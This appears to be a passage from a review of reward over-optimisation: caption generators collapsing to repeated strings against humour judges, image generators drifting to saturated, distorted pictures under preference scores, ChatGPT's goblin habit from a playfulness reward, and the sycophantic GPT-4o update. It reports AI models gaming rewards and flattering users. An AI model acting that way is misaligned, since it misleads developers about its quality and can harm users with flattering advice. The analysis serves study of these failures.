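The two parts of the reward ranked human captions and the baseline's captions in opposite orders. The humour judge gave the human captions an average of 0.81 and the baseline's 0.85, whereas CoVO, with equal weights of 1, gave the human captions 0.89 and the baseline's −0.67. Nearly all of the CoVO gap came from originality. The average value was −2.37 for both sets, so the value term did little to penalise captions that were merely strange.

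#### Runs that hardly moved

At the standard learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, training barely changed the captions. Lange repeated the training with three random seeds for each of five rewards. On 47 test cartoons, every version had an average humour score of 0.847 or 0.848, compared with 0.847 for the baseline. When the same seed was used for sampling, 71% to 74% of the captions were identical to the baseline's.

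To check whether his code was at fault, he replaced the reward with a trivial one that gave 1 for a caption of length five or more and 0 otherwise. This reward rose by 26% in 500 steps, so the optimiser could clearly learn something. He was presumably counting words, since at least a fifth of the captions must have been too short at first. The KL divergence rose from 0.11 to 0.32, compared with 0.015 to 0.053 in the humour run.

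He next tried removing the KL penalty. After 1,500 steps the weights were only 0.17% to 0.20% away from the baseline's, the same range as with a penalty. Raising the group size from 8 to 32, which should give GRPO a less noisy estimate of each caption's advantage, only increased the change in the weights from 0.173% to 0.178%. Ignoring captions with scores close to their group's average did not help either.

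Lange also trained a 2-billion-parameter generator that took the cartoon images as input, using a version of CoVO adapted to images. Its training reward fell by 18%, and the share of distinct captions among those it wrote for a cartoon dropped from 0.76 to 0.32. Its humour score rose by 0.07, but the captions he read described the drawings more than they joked about them.

The ordinary runs had a milder version of the same problem. With the mixed reward, the training score rose from 0.73 to 1.05 in the first 200 steps and then levelled off, while the variety of words in the captions fell from 0.17 to 0.108. The humour score on new cartoons did not change.

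The clearest case of a gamed reward at this learning rate comes from his headline task, in which the generator supplied the replacement word. As intended, training on CoVO made the replacement words less probable under the baseline, by about 0.65 nats on average. But distinct words fell from 22.6% of all replacements to 20.8%, and "hair" became the most common one, rising from 82 uses to 126. The originality score measures how unexpected a word is in one headline, so it doesn't penalise using the same unexpected word in many headlines.

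A generator can also produce bad jokes by imitating its training data. The training data contained many jokes about Donald Trump's hair, and all versions of the generator changed "attack" to "toupee" in a headline about German police arresting a Syrian suspect. The humour judge scored the result highly. The baseline used "toupee" 56 times before any training on the judge's score.

#### Faster learning and collapse

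When Lange raised the learning rate to 5×10⁻⁵, the humour-only run's score rose from 0.846 to 1.093, but the generator wrote the same caption for all 44 validation cartoons. At the standard rate, it had written a different caption for each. The collapsed runs produced strings of "sorry", "myth" and spaces, as well as "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle".

The rise in score was modest. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.247 gives the repeated string only a 56% chance of beating an average baseline caption. The baseline captions' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2. If most of that spread is between captions for the same cartoon, picking the best of eight baseline captions would give an average score of about 1.13, slightly more than the collapsed generator achieved. The generator could therefore have reached a high score without broken text, but broken text was probably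 the easiest method to learn, because the generator could use one string that scores fairly well on every cartoon instead of finding a good caption for each.

The KL penalty is weaker here than its coefficient suggests. GRPO divides the scores by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, but does not divide the penalty, so each nat of divergence offsets only about $\beta\sigma$ of the judge's score. With $\beta = 0.04$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, that is 0.008 per nat, so a gain of 0.247 offsets about 31 nats. That is enough to favour switching to a string that the baseline would produce about once in 30 trillion attempts. The penalty weakens further relative to the judge's score as the captions become more alike, because $\sigma$ shrinks. Once all eight captions in a group are identical, their advantages are zero and only the penalty pulls the generator back towards the baseline.

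The versions trained with CoVO collapsed at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate at which the humour-only version collapsed, although Lange had hoped that CoVO would prevent collapse by requiring relevance. The formula for originality may explain this. It averages over tokens, so a caption consisting of one improbable word can score higher than a normal caption, whose average is lowered by predictable tokens such as articles and word endings.

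The generator trained with the mixed reward at a high learning rate had the worst humour score, 0.621. This was well below the baseline, so the generator had not learned to exploit the humour judge. Either CoVO had outweighed the judge or the large steps had broken the model.

#### PPO and repeated DPO

Other algorithms did no better with the same mixed reward. PPO's humour score peaked at 0.8775 after 50 steps, 1.9% above the baseline, and had dropped below the baseline by step 350. The peak may be noise, because these checks used a fixed set of only 10 or 20 cartoons. With one caption for each, the average would have a standard error of about 0.05, three times the gain. After training, PPO's score was 0.0015 above the baseline on the test cartoons and 0.0054 below it on the validation cartoons.

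A single round of DPO raised the combined score by 0.051 standard deviations, nearly all of it from CoVO, while the humour score rose from 0.845 to 0.851. Lange then repeated the process for up to five rounds, each time with new captions from the latest generator. Most of the first round's gain disappeared by the second or third round.

The failures were visible in the captions sampled for training. In runs with a sampling temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the choice of words is), the captions became 2.5 times longer, which raised CoVO and lowered humour. In runs at 0.7, they turned into a jumble of several languages. However, the captions generated for evaluation, at 0.8, looked normal.

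A temperature between the two surprisingly hides both problems, and another setting may be responsible. When sampling for training, the generator chose from the most likely tokens that together made up 99% of the probability. The limit was 90% for evaluation, which removes many of the unlikely tokens that can start a drift. A developer who reads only the evaluation captions could miss such a drift, even though the next round will train on it.

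### Larson's three training runs

Larson trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much larger model, to reply to a colleague in his simulated office conversations. He used GRPO with groups of eight conversations for three runs of 200 updates, each continuing from the last. The reward was a weighted sum of scores for staying on topic, avoiding repetition and being funny, with penalties for forbidden formats. The humour score was the laughter predicted by the audience model, and its weight was 0.3 in the first run and 0.6 in the other two.

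Before each run, he wrote down his criteria for success. For the last run, he required gains of at least 0.02 in the combined score and 0.015 in the humour score, with the humour gain at least twice its standard error. He then compared the trained model with the original on matched conversations that neither had seen in training.

| Run | Matched pairs | Gain in combined score | Gain in humour score |
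|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 0.0593 | about 0.001 |
| Second | 1,000 | 0.0257 | 0.0032 |
| Third | 1,000 | 0.0903 | 0.0092 |
| Third, new conversations | 1,000 | 0.0951 | 0.0148 |
| Third, new conversations again | 1,000 | 0.1092 | 0.0086 |

The first run improved formatting more than humour. The number of conversations that scored zero because they failed the format checks fell from 106 to 81. Among the 335 pairs in which neither model scored zero, the average gain was 0.0210. Larson concludes that about two thirds of the improvement came from avoiding zeros. Weighted by the number of pairs, the share is about three quarters, because a gain of 0.0210 over 335 pairs adds 0.014 to the average over all 500.

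The second run doubled the weight on humour but missed both of its targets. When Larson rescored the same conversations with laughter removed from the text, the humour gain shrank from 0.0032 to 0.0001.

The third run used the revised scorer, new training conversations and four times as many values in each LoRA update. Conversations with a score of zero fell from 184 to 110 in 1,000. The average score of the others rose only from 0.80 to 0.83, so about two thirds of the gain again came from fewer zeros. The humour score $T$ rose by 0.0092, from about 0.22. This increased the factor $1 + 0.5T$, and thus the combined score, by about 0.4%, or roughly 0.003 of the total gain of 0.0903.

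Training probably produced a real but small gain in the humour predicted by the audience model. Averaged over the three evaluations, the gain was about 0.011, four times its standard error. That corresponds to about 0.2 nats, or a 22% increase in an initially tiny probability of laughter. The gain missed Larson's target in all three evaluations, once by only 0.0002. No people compared the trained model with the original, so the gain may not mean funnier replies.

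The combined score was meant to reward replies without stray characters or stage directions, which users would presumably prefer, so its rise was not gaming in the usual sense. But the combined score could be mistaken for a measure of humour. Larson avoided this by setting a separate target for humour in advance.

### Gaming or a weak signal

The kind of shortcut a generator finds seems to depend on the judge. GPT-4.1 was trained on a great deal of text, good and bad, and the jokes it scored highly were at least readable. Lange's judge was trained only on proper captions, and his fast runs ended in broken strings. If this pattern holds, gaming a prompted language model will be harder to notice, since the outputs still look like jokes. The experiments differed in many other ways, including how fast the generators learned, so they cannot show that the judge caused the difference.

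If a generator is gaming a judge, the judge's score has to rise. The score rose in Zhang and colleagues' PPO run while a second judge's ratings of the captions collapsed, which makes this the clearest example of over-optimisation among the four. The score also rose in Lange's fast humour-only run. In his slow caption runs, however, the humour judge's score on new cartoons stayed flat, and in Larson's runs the humour score hardly moved, so a weak training signal describes those results better than gaming does.

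GRPO does not use human opinions, so it can raise a judge's score whether or not that score matches what people find funny. An inaccurate judge therefore cannot by itself explain a flat score. But to score higher on new cartoons, the generator needs to learn a change that helps across cartoons. If the judge scores questions higher on one cartoon and statements higher on the next for no consistent reason, the updates mostly cancel out.

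Suppose each cartoon pushes the generator with strength 1 in its own direction and with strength 0.1 in a direction that all cartoons share. Over 1,000 cartoons, the separate pushes add up to about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32, if they are independent, while the shared pushes add up to 100. The shared direction could lead to better jokes, but with a weak judge it is more likely to favour a surface cue, such as length or a stock phrase. A weak signal can therefore lead the generator to game the judge once training runs long enough or takes larger steps. That would fit Lange's results, in which the generator changed little at first and then collapsed onto a single caption.

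Lange also attributes the flat scores to the fine-tuned baseline already being close to its ceiling, but his own findings count against this. He classified 1,400 captions for two cartoons, pooled from all versions of the generator, and found no humour in 504. Participants in his study also strongly preferred human captions to the baseline's. The jokes could therefore have improved, and the collapsed run shows that the score could have risen too.

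Larson's reward design probably weakened the signal. He averaged the reward over a whole conversation, so a witty reply shared its credit with nine ordinary ones. He notes that he did not test a reward that assigns credit more precisely, and that his results do not show that models can't learn conversational humour.

The cause of the collapse Lange observed is also still partly unclear. A run with random scores at the high learning rate would have shown whether large steps alone can reduce the generator to one caption. His trivial length reward doesn't answer this, because he used it to investigate the slow runs. The humour-only run at 5×10⁻⁶ may be more informative than runs at either extreme of learning rate, since its steps were ten times larger than those of the standard runs and it had not collapsed. But participants in his study saw trained captions only from the standard learning rate.

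## Training image generators against preference scores

Image generators respond much more strongly to a learned score than the language models did in Lange's slow runs or Larson's three runs, so image experiments show more clearly what happens as a score keeps rising.

### From human choices to a picture score

To build a picture judge, researchers show people two pictures generated from the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a network on the choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry loss, as for captions. The 2023 judges ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 (the second Human Preference Score) start from CLIP or BLIP, models that relate pictures to descriptions. HPSv3, from 2025, starts from a 7-billion-parameter language model that also takes images as input, and its training set has more than a million pairs.

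Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, turned an image generator into a judge. They took Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an open generator with about 8 billion parameters, and fed it each finished picture with a trace of added noise, because its original training had used noisy pictures. A small network converts the signals in four of the generator's 38 layers into a score. They used the same human choices as HPSv3, then measured how often each judge picked the picture people preferred:

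| Human choices from | ImageReward judge | PickScore judge | HPSv2 judge | HPSv3 judge | DiT-Reward judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward test set | 65.1% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| PickScore test set | 61.1% | 70.5% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| HPDv2 | 74.0% | 79.8% | 83.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| HPDv3 | 58.6% | 65.6% | 65.3% | 76.9% | 77.6% |

The two newest judges have their largest lead on HPDv3, which contains pictures from more recent generators. Part of their training data came from the same collection, so the comparison favours them. Still, the low accuracy of the 2023 judges on newer pictures suggests that picture judges go out of date. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes a similar problem within a single training run. The judge stays fixed while the generator's pictures become less like those the judge was trained on, so the scores become less accurate.

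A judge can do well on these tests without checking closely whether a picture matches its prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, explain this by splitting the score for a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$ into two parts:

$$r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the picture's average score over all prompts, and $m(x,c)$ is the part that depends on the prompt. When two pictures share a prompt, the judge can often predict the human choice from $a(x)$ alone, because one picture is more attractive. When one picture comes with two descriptions, $a(x)$ cancels out, so the scores differ only in how well each description matches the picture.

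Su and colleagues tested whether judges could tell a correct description of a picture from an incorrect one. On a benchmark about the positions of objects, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 were right 50% to 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. HPSv3 scored 86%, but the language model it was built from scored 97%. Training on human choices lowered that model's average accuracy on eight tests from 89.4% to 76.5%, while raising its agreement with people on ImageReward's test set from 56.6% to 66.8%. A generator trained on such a judge may therefore lose little of its score when it ignores part of the prompt.

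### How the score reaches the generator

Diffusion and flow models, the most common image generators, start from random noise and turn it into a picture over several dozen steps. In a flow model, each step has the form

$$x_{i-1} = x_i - h_i\, v_\theta(x_i, c)$$

where $x_i$ is the partly formed picture, $h_i$ is the step size, and $v_\theta$ is the direction that the network with weights $\theta$ predicts. The finished picture is $x_0$.

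Reinforcement learning treats every step as a decision and scores only the finished picture. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, called their version DDPO. Its basic form changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0,c) \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{i-1} \mid x_i, c) \Big]$$

which makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more probable. The judge contributes a single number per picture, so anything that returns a number can serve as the judge, including a closed commercial model.

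This method needs random steps, but a flow model normally adds no randomness after the initial noise. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise at each step and corrects the step so that the overall distribution of pictures stays the same. It then applies GRPO to groups of pictures generated from the same prompt.

Reward backpropagation needs a judge whose inner workings are open. Such a judge is a chain of differentiable operations, and so is the generator, so the developer can calculate directly how each weight affects the score:

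$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor $\partial r/\partial x_0$ has one entry for every value in the picture, showing which way to change that value to raise the score. That change may improve the picture or exploit a mistake in the judge. With reinforcement learning, by contrast, the generator has to produce a picture that exploits a mistake before training can reinforce it.

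Following the score's gradient can raise the score far more than comparing random samples. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. Suppose that changing any one of them by one brightness level moves the score up or down by 0.00001, that these effects add up, and that nobody can see the changes. The gradient shows which way to shift each value, and making all these one-level shifts raises the score by about 7.9. The best of 16 random patterns of one-level changes would raise it by about 0.016. The example exaggerates the gradient's advantage, because a generator cannot set each value separately, and reinforcement learning combines information from many groups of pictures.

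Developers backpropagate through only part of the process. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* that storing the intermediate results of every step takes too much memory, and that multiplying the derivatives of many steps can make the gradient explode. The method published with ImageReward keeps one late step in the gradient calculation and scores an estimate of the finished picture. Wang, Niu and colleagues' own method, FlowBP, generates the picture normally and then recalculates a few chosen steps with gradients.

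The claim that backpropagation leads to more gaming is less certain than the argument suggests. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an earlier study that proposed it as a hypothesis and offered reinforcement learning as the more robust option. The 2026 paper's own experiments, like those on DiT-Reward, used reinforcement learning and still led to gaming.

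### What DDPO and Flow-GRPO reported

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several rewards, including an aesthetic score from a model trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. As it trained on prompts naming common animals, the generator shifted from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. Most of the highest-rated pictures in the scoring model's training data were artworks, so the drawings may reflect the raters' taste as much as a flaw in the model. Someone who wanted a photograph would still find the change unwelcome.

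Simpler rewards in the same study led to obvious shortcuts. A reward for small image files produced smooth subjects without backgrounds, and a reward for large files produced fine noise and sharp edges. Another reward compared the prompt with a language model's description of the picture. The pictures followed the prompts better, but nearly all became more cartoon-like or artistic. Black and colleagues suggest this happened because scenes such as animals washing dishes appeared mostly as cartoons in the generator's training data, or because simple drawings were easier for the language model to describe. They left the study of over-optimisation to later work.

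Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without a KL penalty. At each step, the trained generator and its frozen copy predict a normal distribution for the next partly formed picture, both with the same variance $s^2$. The divergence for the step is therefore the squared distance between the two means, divided by $2s^2$. One reward used an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects, and another was PickScore. Liu and colleagues also measured technical quality with DeQA, an automatic scorer that was not part of the reward:

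| Reward | KL penalty | Task score before | Task score after | DeQA before | DeQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object checks | no | 0.63 | 0.95 | 4.07 | 2.77 |
| Object checks | yes | 0.63 | 0.95 | 4.07 | 4.01 |
| PickScore | no | 21.72 | 23.41 | 4.07 | 4.16 |
| PickScore | yes | 21.72 | 23.31 | 4.07 | 4.22 |

Training on the object checks without the penalty caused a large drop in picture quality. Adding the penalty let the generator reach the same task score with hardly any change in quality, though training took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than stop training early, although it had worked much like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' text experiments.

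Without a penalty, the PickScore run converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. The run still looks successful in the table, because DeQA scores one picture at a time and cannot detect the lack of variety. Liu and colleagues also point out that PickScore probably overlaps with the quality measures they used as a check. With the penalty, the pictures stayed varied, although the model still occasionally gamed the score on some prompts.

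*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that reward hacking is inevitable without some restraint of this kind. Variety is lost because, when the judge scores pictures separately, the generator gets the highest average score by always producing the top-scoring picture for each prompt. Even a judge that rated every picture perfectly would therefore push the generator towards repetition.

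### DiT-Reward and HPSv3 under the same training

Yang and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train two copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, one on DiT-Reward and one on HPSv3. Both runs used the same prompts, group size (16), KL coefficient (0.01) and other main settings. Training on DiT-Reward raised the generator's average score on evaluation pictures from −0.94 to 5.06. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 6-point gap means people would choose the picture made after training 99.8% of the time.

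Every 60 training steps, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rated pictures for 2,048 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. Neither model took part in the training. The figures for the trained generators are averages over 18 matched checkpoints, from step 60 to step 1,080:

| Outside judge | Untrained generator | Trained on DiT-Reward | Trained on HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 7.41 | 7.18 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.53 | 7.02 | 6.61 |

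Both outside judges rated the generator trained on DiT-Reward above the one trained on HPSv3 at every checkpoint. Average gains over the untrained generator were modest, and GPT-5's average rating for the HPSv3 generator was below the untrained level. These averages include barely trained and over-trained checkpoints, so each generator's best checkpoint was better than its average. In the DiT-Reward run, the outside ratings peaked while the training score kept rising. By about step 1,020, reward hacking was visible in both generators' pictures.

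The outside judges also scored realism, detail and prompt-following separately. GPT-5 scored the DiT-Reward generator 0.38 points higher than the HPSv3 one on realism and 0.49 higher on detail, but 0.09 lower on following the prompt. Gemini-3-Flash scored it 0.62 higher on realism and 0.68 higher on detail, but 0.10 lower on following the prompt. The two generators followed prompts about equally well at first, and the gap appeared later in training.

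This is good evidence that a rising score had stopped tracking the outside judges' ratings, but weaker evidence that DiT-Reward is the better judge to train on. Yang and colleagues did only one training run per judge, so the 18 checkpoints do not show how much the result would vary between runs. The outside judges are also models, and may share some of the errors that the generators exploited. The lead on detail is particularly hard to interpret because both generators eventually filled their pictures with invented detail. The outside judges were instructed to rate relevant details, but they might have given credit for irrelevant ones too.

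In both runs, faces and objects became rigid and front-facing, and the pictures drifted towards a favoured style and followed the prompt less closely. Other faults depended on the judge. The generator trained against HPSv3 drifted towards strong colours and high contrast, sometimes with implausible shapes. The DiT-Reward generator preserved overall structure better, but its colours could become dull, and faces appeared where they didn't belong.

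The two reward models were trained on the same human choices and were almost equally accurate on HPDv3, at 76.9% and 77.6%. But their scores for pictures unlike those people had compared depend on how each network generalises, and the networks were pretrained differently. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network trained to generate pictures is better at assessing structure, while one trained on language follows instructions better. The inputs also differed, since DiT-Reward scored the generator's compressed internal version of each picture and HPSv3 scored the finished pixels.

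A second judge trained on the same human choices could therefore reveal some gaming of the first. For example, DiT-Reward might give lower scores to the strong colours that came from training against HPSv3. Frontal faces appeared under both judges, so neither is likely to be a good check on those. The faces could come from the shared human choices, the shared starting generator or the training method, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

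### Faults that several judges miss

Hong and colleagues compared rewards more systematically using Janus-Pro, a generator that builds a picture from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. They trained it for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards: HPSv2, an object detector, a model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt, and a combination of HPSv2 and the detector. They tracked the results with eight automatic measures.

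Training mostly raised the measures closest to the reward. Using HPSv2 as the reward raised the aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of correct objects and meaning. Using the detector or the matching model had the opposite effect, and the pictures became simple scenes centred on an object. PickScore and two other measures did not improve consistently under any reward. In the HPSv2 run, the measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

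The generator trained against HPSv2 also produced over-saturated colours, which fits the complaint about HPSv2 in *Pref-GRPO*. Adding the detector moderated the changes but did not remove the over-saturation.

All four rewards led to structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards penalise such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with an obvious error. HPSv2 scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, which is close to guessing. ImageReward did so in 133, with seven ties, and the object detector gave equal scores in 143. The aesthetic score was higher for the clean picture in only 84 pairs, about 2.4 standard errors below half. These results show that a generator could make such errors without reliably losing points. They do not prove that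 the errors themselves raised scores, because the two pictures in a pair could differ in other ways.

GPT-4o's ratings of the trained generators are less uniformly bad. It rated two sizes of Janus-Pro on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after training on HPSv2:

| Generator | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, untrained | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
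| 1 billion parameters, trained | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion parameters, trained | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The smaller generator improved on all three measures, whereas the larger one's images became more attractive but less realistic. One explanation is that training against even a flawed judge can improve a weak generator, while a stronger one has less room to improve and is more easily made worse by the judge's errors. GPT-4o may also have missed some structural errors. A judge that helps a small generator in a trial run may still harm a larger one.

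### What pictures share with text

Text generators have drifted towards one favoured style in much the same way. GPT-4.1's ratings led a language model towards absurd jokes, and one of Raychev and colleagues' generators opened 94% of its stories with the same line. Lange's collapsed generator lost more variety than the PickScore generator, as it wrote the same caption for every cartoon. The PickScore generator still responded to the prompt, but produced nearly the same image each time for a given prompt.

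Image generators and caption judges can both neglect the prompt. In one example from Su and colleagues, the prompt asked for a two-dimensional logo on a white background, and a generator trained on HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on black. The example was selected, but it is consistent with the judge's weak performance on matching pictures with descriptions. Lange's judge similarly scored generic captions above ones that depended on the drawing. In both cases, the part of the score that ignores the prompt, $a(x)$, seems to have outweighed the part that depends on it.

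Over-saturated colour has no exact equivalent in captions. Colour varies continuously, so a generator can make its pictures slightly more vivid with each update and earn a slightly higher score. Changing a word in a caption is a larger step and may spoil the joke. Length is the closest parallel in text, because a generator can increase it gradually.

Judges often fail to penalise duplicated limbs, just as they often fail to penalise broken text. But duplicated limbs usually affect only part of a picture, and the rest can still be attractive enough to earn a high score. A viewer may need to look closely to find an extra hand, whereas anyone who read one of Lange's strings of "sorry" would have noticed that it was broken from beginning to end.

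## Preference scores in prose and chat assistants

A verbal habit can be harder to notice than an extra hand in a picture, because each answer that contains it may be fine on its own. The best-documented case in a released product is ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a reward for playful language.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

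After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute frequencies and says the rise did not look especially alarming at the time.

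GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. One of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", added a hidden instruction to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of the word as a response without that personality.

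The instruction could account for some of that, since a model told to be playful will use more whimsical metaphors. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. Keeping the task the same controls for subjects such as folklore, where these words will appear under any reward. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

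The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would favour the creatures only 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless the datasets overlapped heavily.

The percentage does not measure the size of the advantage. Even a small advantage could have been enough under a method such as GRPO, which can amplify tiny differences in score, but OpenAI does not name the algorithm it used.

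OpenAI's account also does not explain why the reward favoured these words. The judge may have scored goblins as a sign of playfulness, or outputs with goblins may also have been livelier in other ways and scored well for that. Replacing "little goblin" with "little bug" and scoring the answer again could separate the two explanations, but the account mentions no such test.

#### How the habit left its personality

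OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without it. To see whether training had spread the habit to responses without the instruction, the company tracked how often the words appeared with and without it during training. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

A simple mechanism would produce this pattern. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If training adds 1.1 to the score of "goblin" wherever the word might occur, its probability roughly triples in every context where it was small, from one in 100 to about three in 100, or from one in 10,000 to about three in 10,000. Both personalities use the same network weights, so a change trained for one also affects the other unless the model learns to distinguish them, and the reward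 did not penalise goblins elsewhere.

The habit could also spread through training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style and some of the rewarded outputs happen to mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Developers then reuse some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained on them learns to write about goblins by imitation. The examples can teach the habit even if the next model never receives the original reward.

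Imitation alone would keep the word's frequency constant. The frequency rises if the selection of examples also favours the word. Suppose one output in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and such outputs are 1.5 times as likely as others to be chosen for the next round of fine-tuning. A model that copies its examples perfectly will mention goblins in about 1.5 outputs per 1,000 after one round and 7.6 after five.

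OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal habits, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This fits the loop but does not show how many of the examples came from rewarded outputs or how much of the increase they caused. The parallel rise during reinforcement learning is stronger evidence because OpenAI observed it as training took place.

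#### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It was released without a Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

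Employees noticed the problem as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex that, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction suppresses the words without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex without it.

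OpenAI reports that the reward favoured a surface cue and that training amplified it. This is very likely reward hacking, but a blind comparison of answers with and without the creatures is still needed to show whether people also preferred the answers with them. A single goblin may make an answer more playful, and OpenAI itself calls a lone "little goblin" harmless or even charming. All the evidence comes from OpenAI. Outside reports repeat its figures, and nobody else has had access to the rewards or the training data.

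Repetition probably caused much of the harm. A judge that scores one answer at a time cannot detect that the previous fifty used the same metaphor. The habit was also too small to affect the results of ordinary tests, because a model that calls a software fault a gremlin can still fix it.

### User approval in the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began to reverse the update three days later because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

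Among other changes, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. These ratings came directly from people rather than from a language model's guess about what people like. But users rate an answer by how much it pleases them at the time. Someone who is told that a poor business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up and regret the advice months later.

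OpenAI's explanation involves the combination of several changes more than this reward alone. Its models learn from several rewards with different weights, and the company believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. In simplified form, with only two rewards, the total is

$$r = w_1\, r_{\text{primary}} + w_2\, r_{\text{user}}$$

Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply to the business plan 0.3 points above a flattering one, and the reward from user ratings scores the flattering reply 0.5 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid reply leads by 0.14. Moving 0.1 of the weight to user ratings cuts the candid reply's lead to 0.06, and moving another 0.1 puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.02. Two changes that each look safe when tested separately can therefore reverse the ranking when developers combine them.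 OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before merging them into one model.

In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, longer one, published on 2 May, it calls its findings an early assessment and says several changes may each have contributed, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data. It adds that user ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

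#### Good results before the launch

The update did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches measured flattery. The company released the update because of the positive user trial and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a weak check on the new reward because it partly measured the same thing. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the results it examines in such trials, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training teaches a model to collect more thumbs-up ratings by agreeing with people, a trial that counts those ratings will record an improvement. The testers' unease was less precise evidence, but it did not depend on the ratings.

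The voters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests showed no preference for flattery, but they were comparing answers to other people's requests. ChatGPT's raters are the people being flattered, and they normally see one answer at a time, without a plainer version to compare it with.

OpenAI has established that the updated model flattered users, and the reward from user ratings likely contributed. To show that this reward caused the change, the company would need to train the same update without it and measure how much the flattery fell. OpenAI reports no such comparison in either explanation. Whether to call the result reward hacking also depends on what the ratings were supposed to represent. They measured users' approval of each answer fairly well, so the term doesn't fit if approval was the goal. But OpenAI's first statement implies that it wanted ChatGPT to be useful to users over time,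 and if so, the model gained approval in a way that undermined that goal.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

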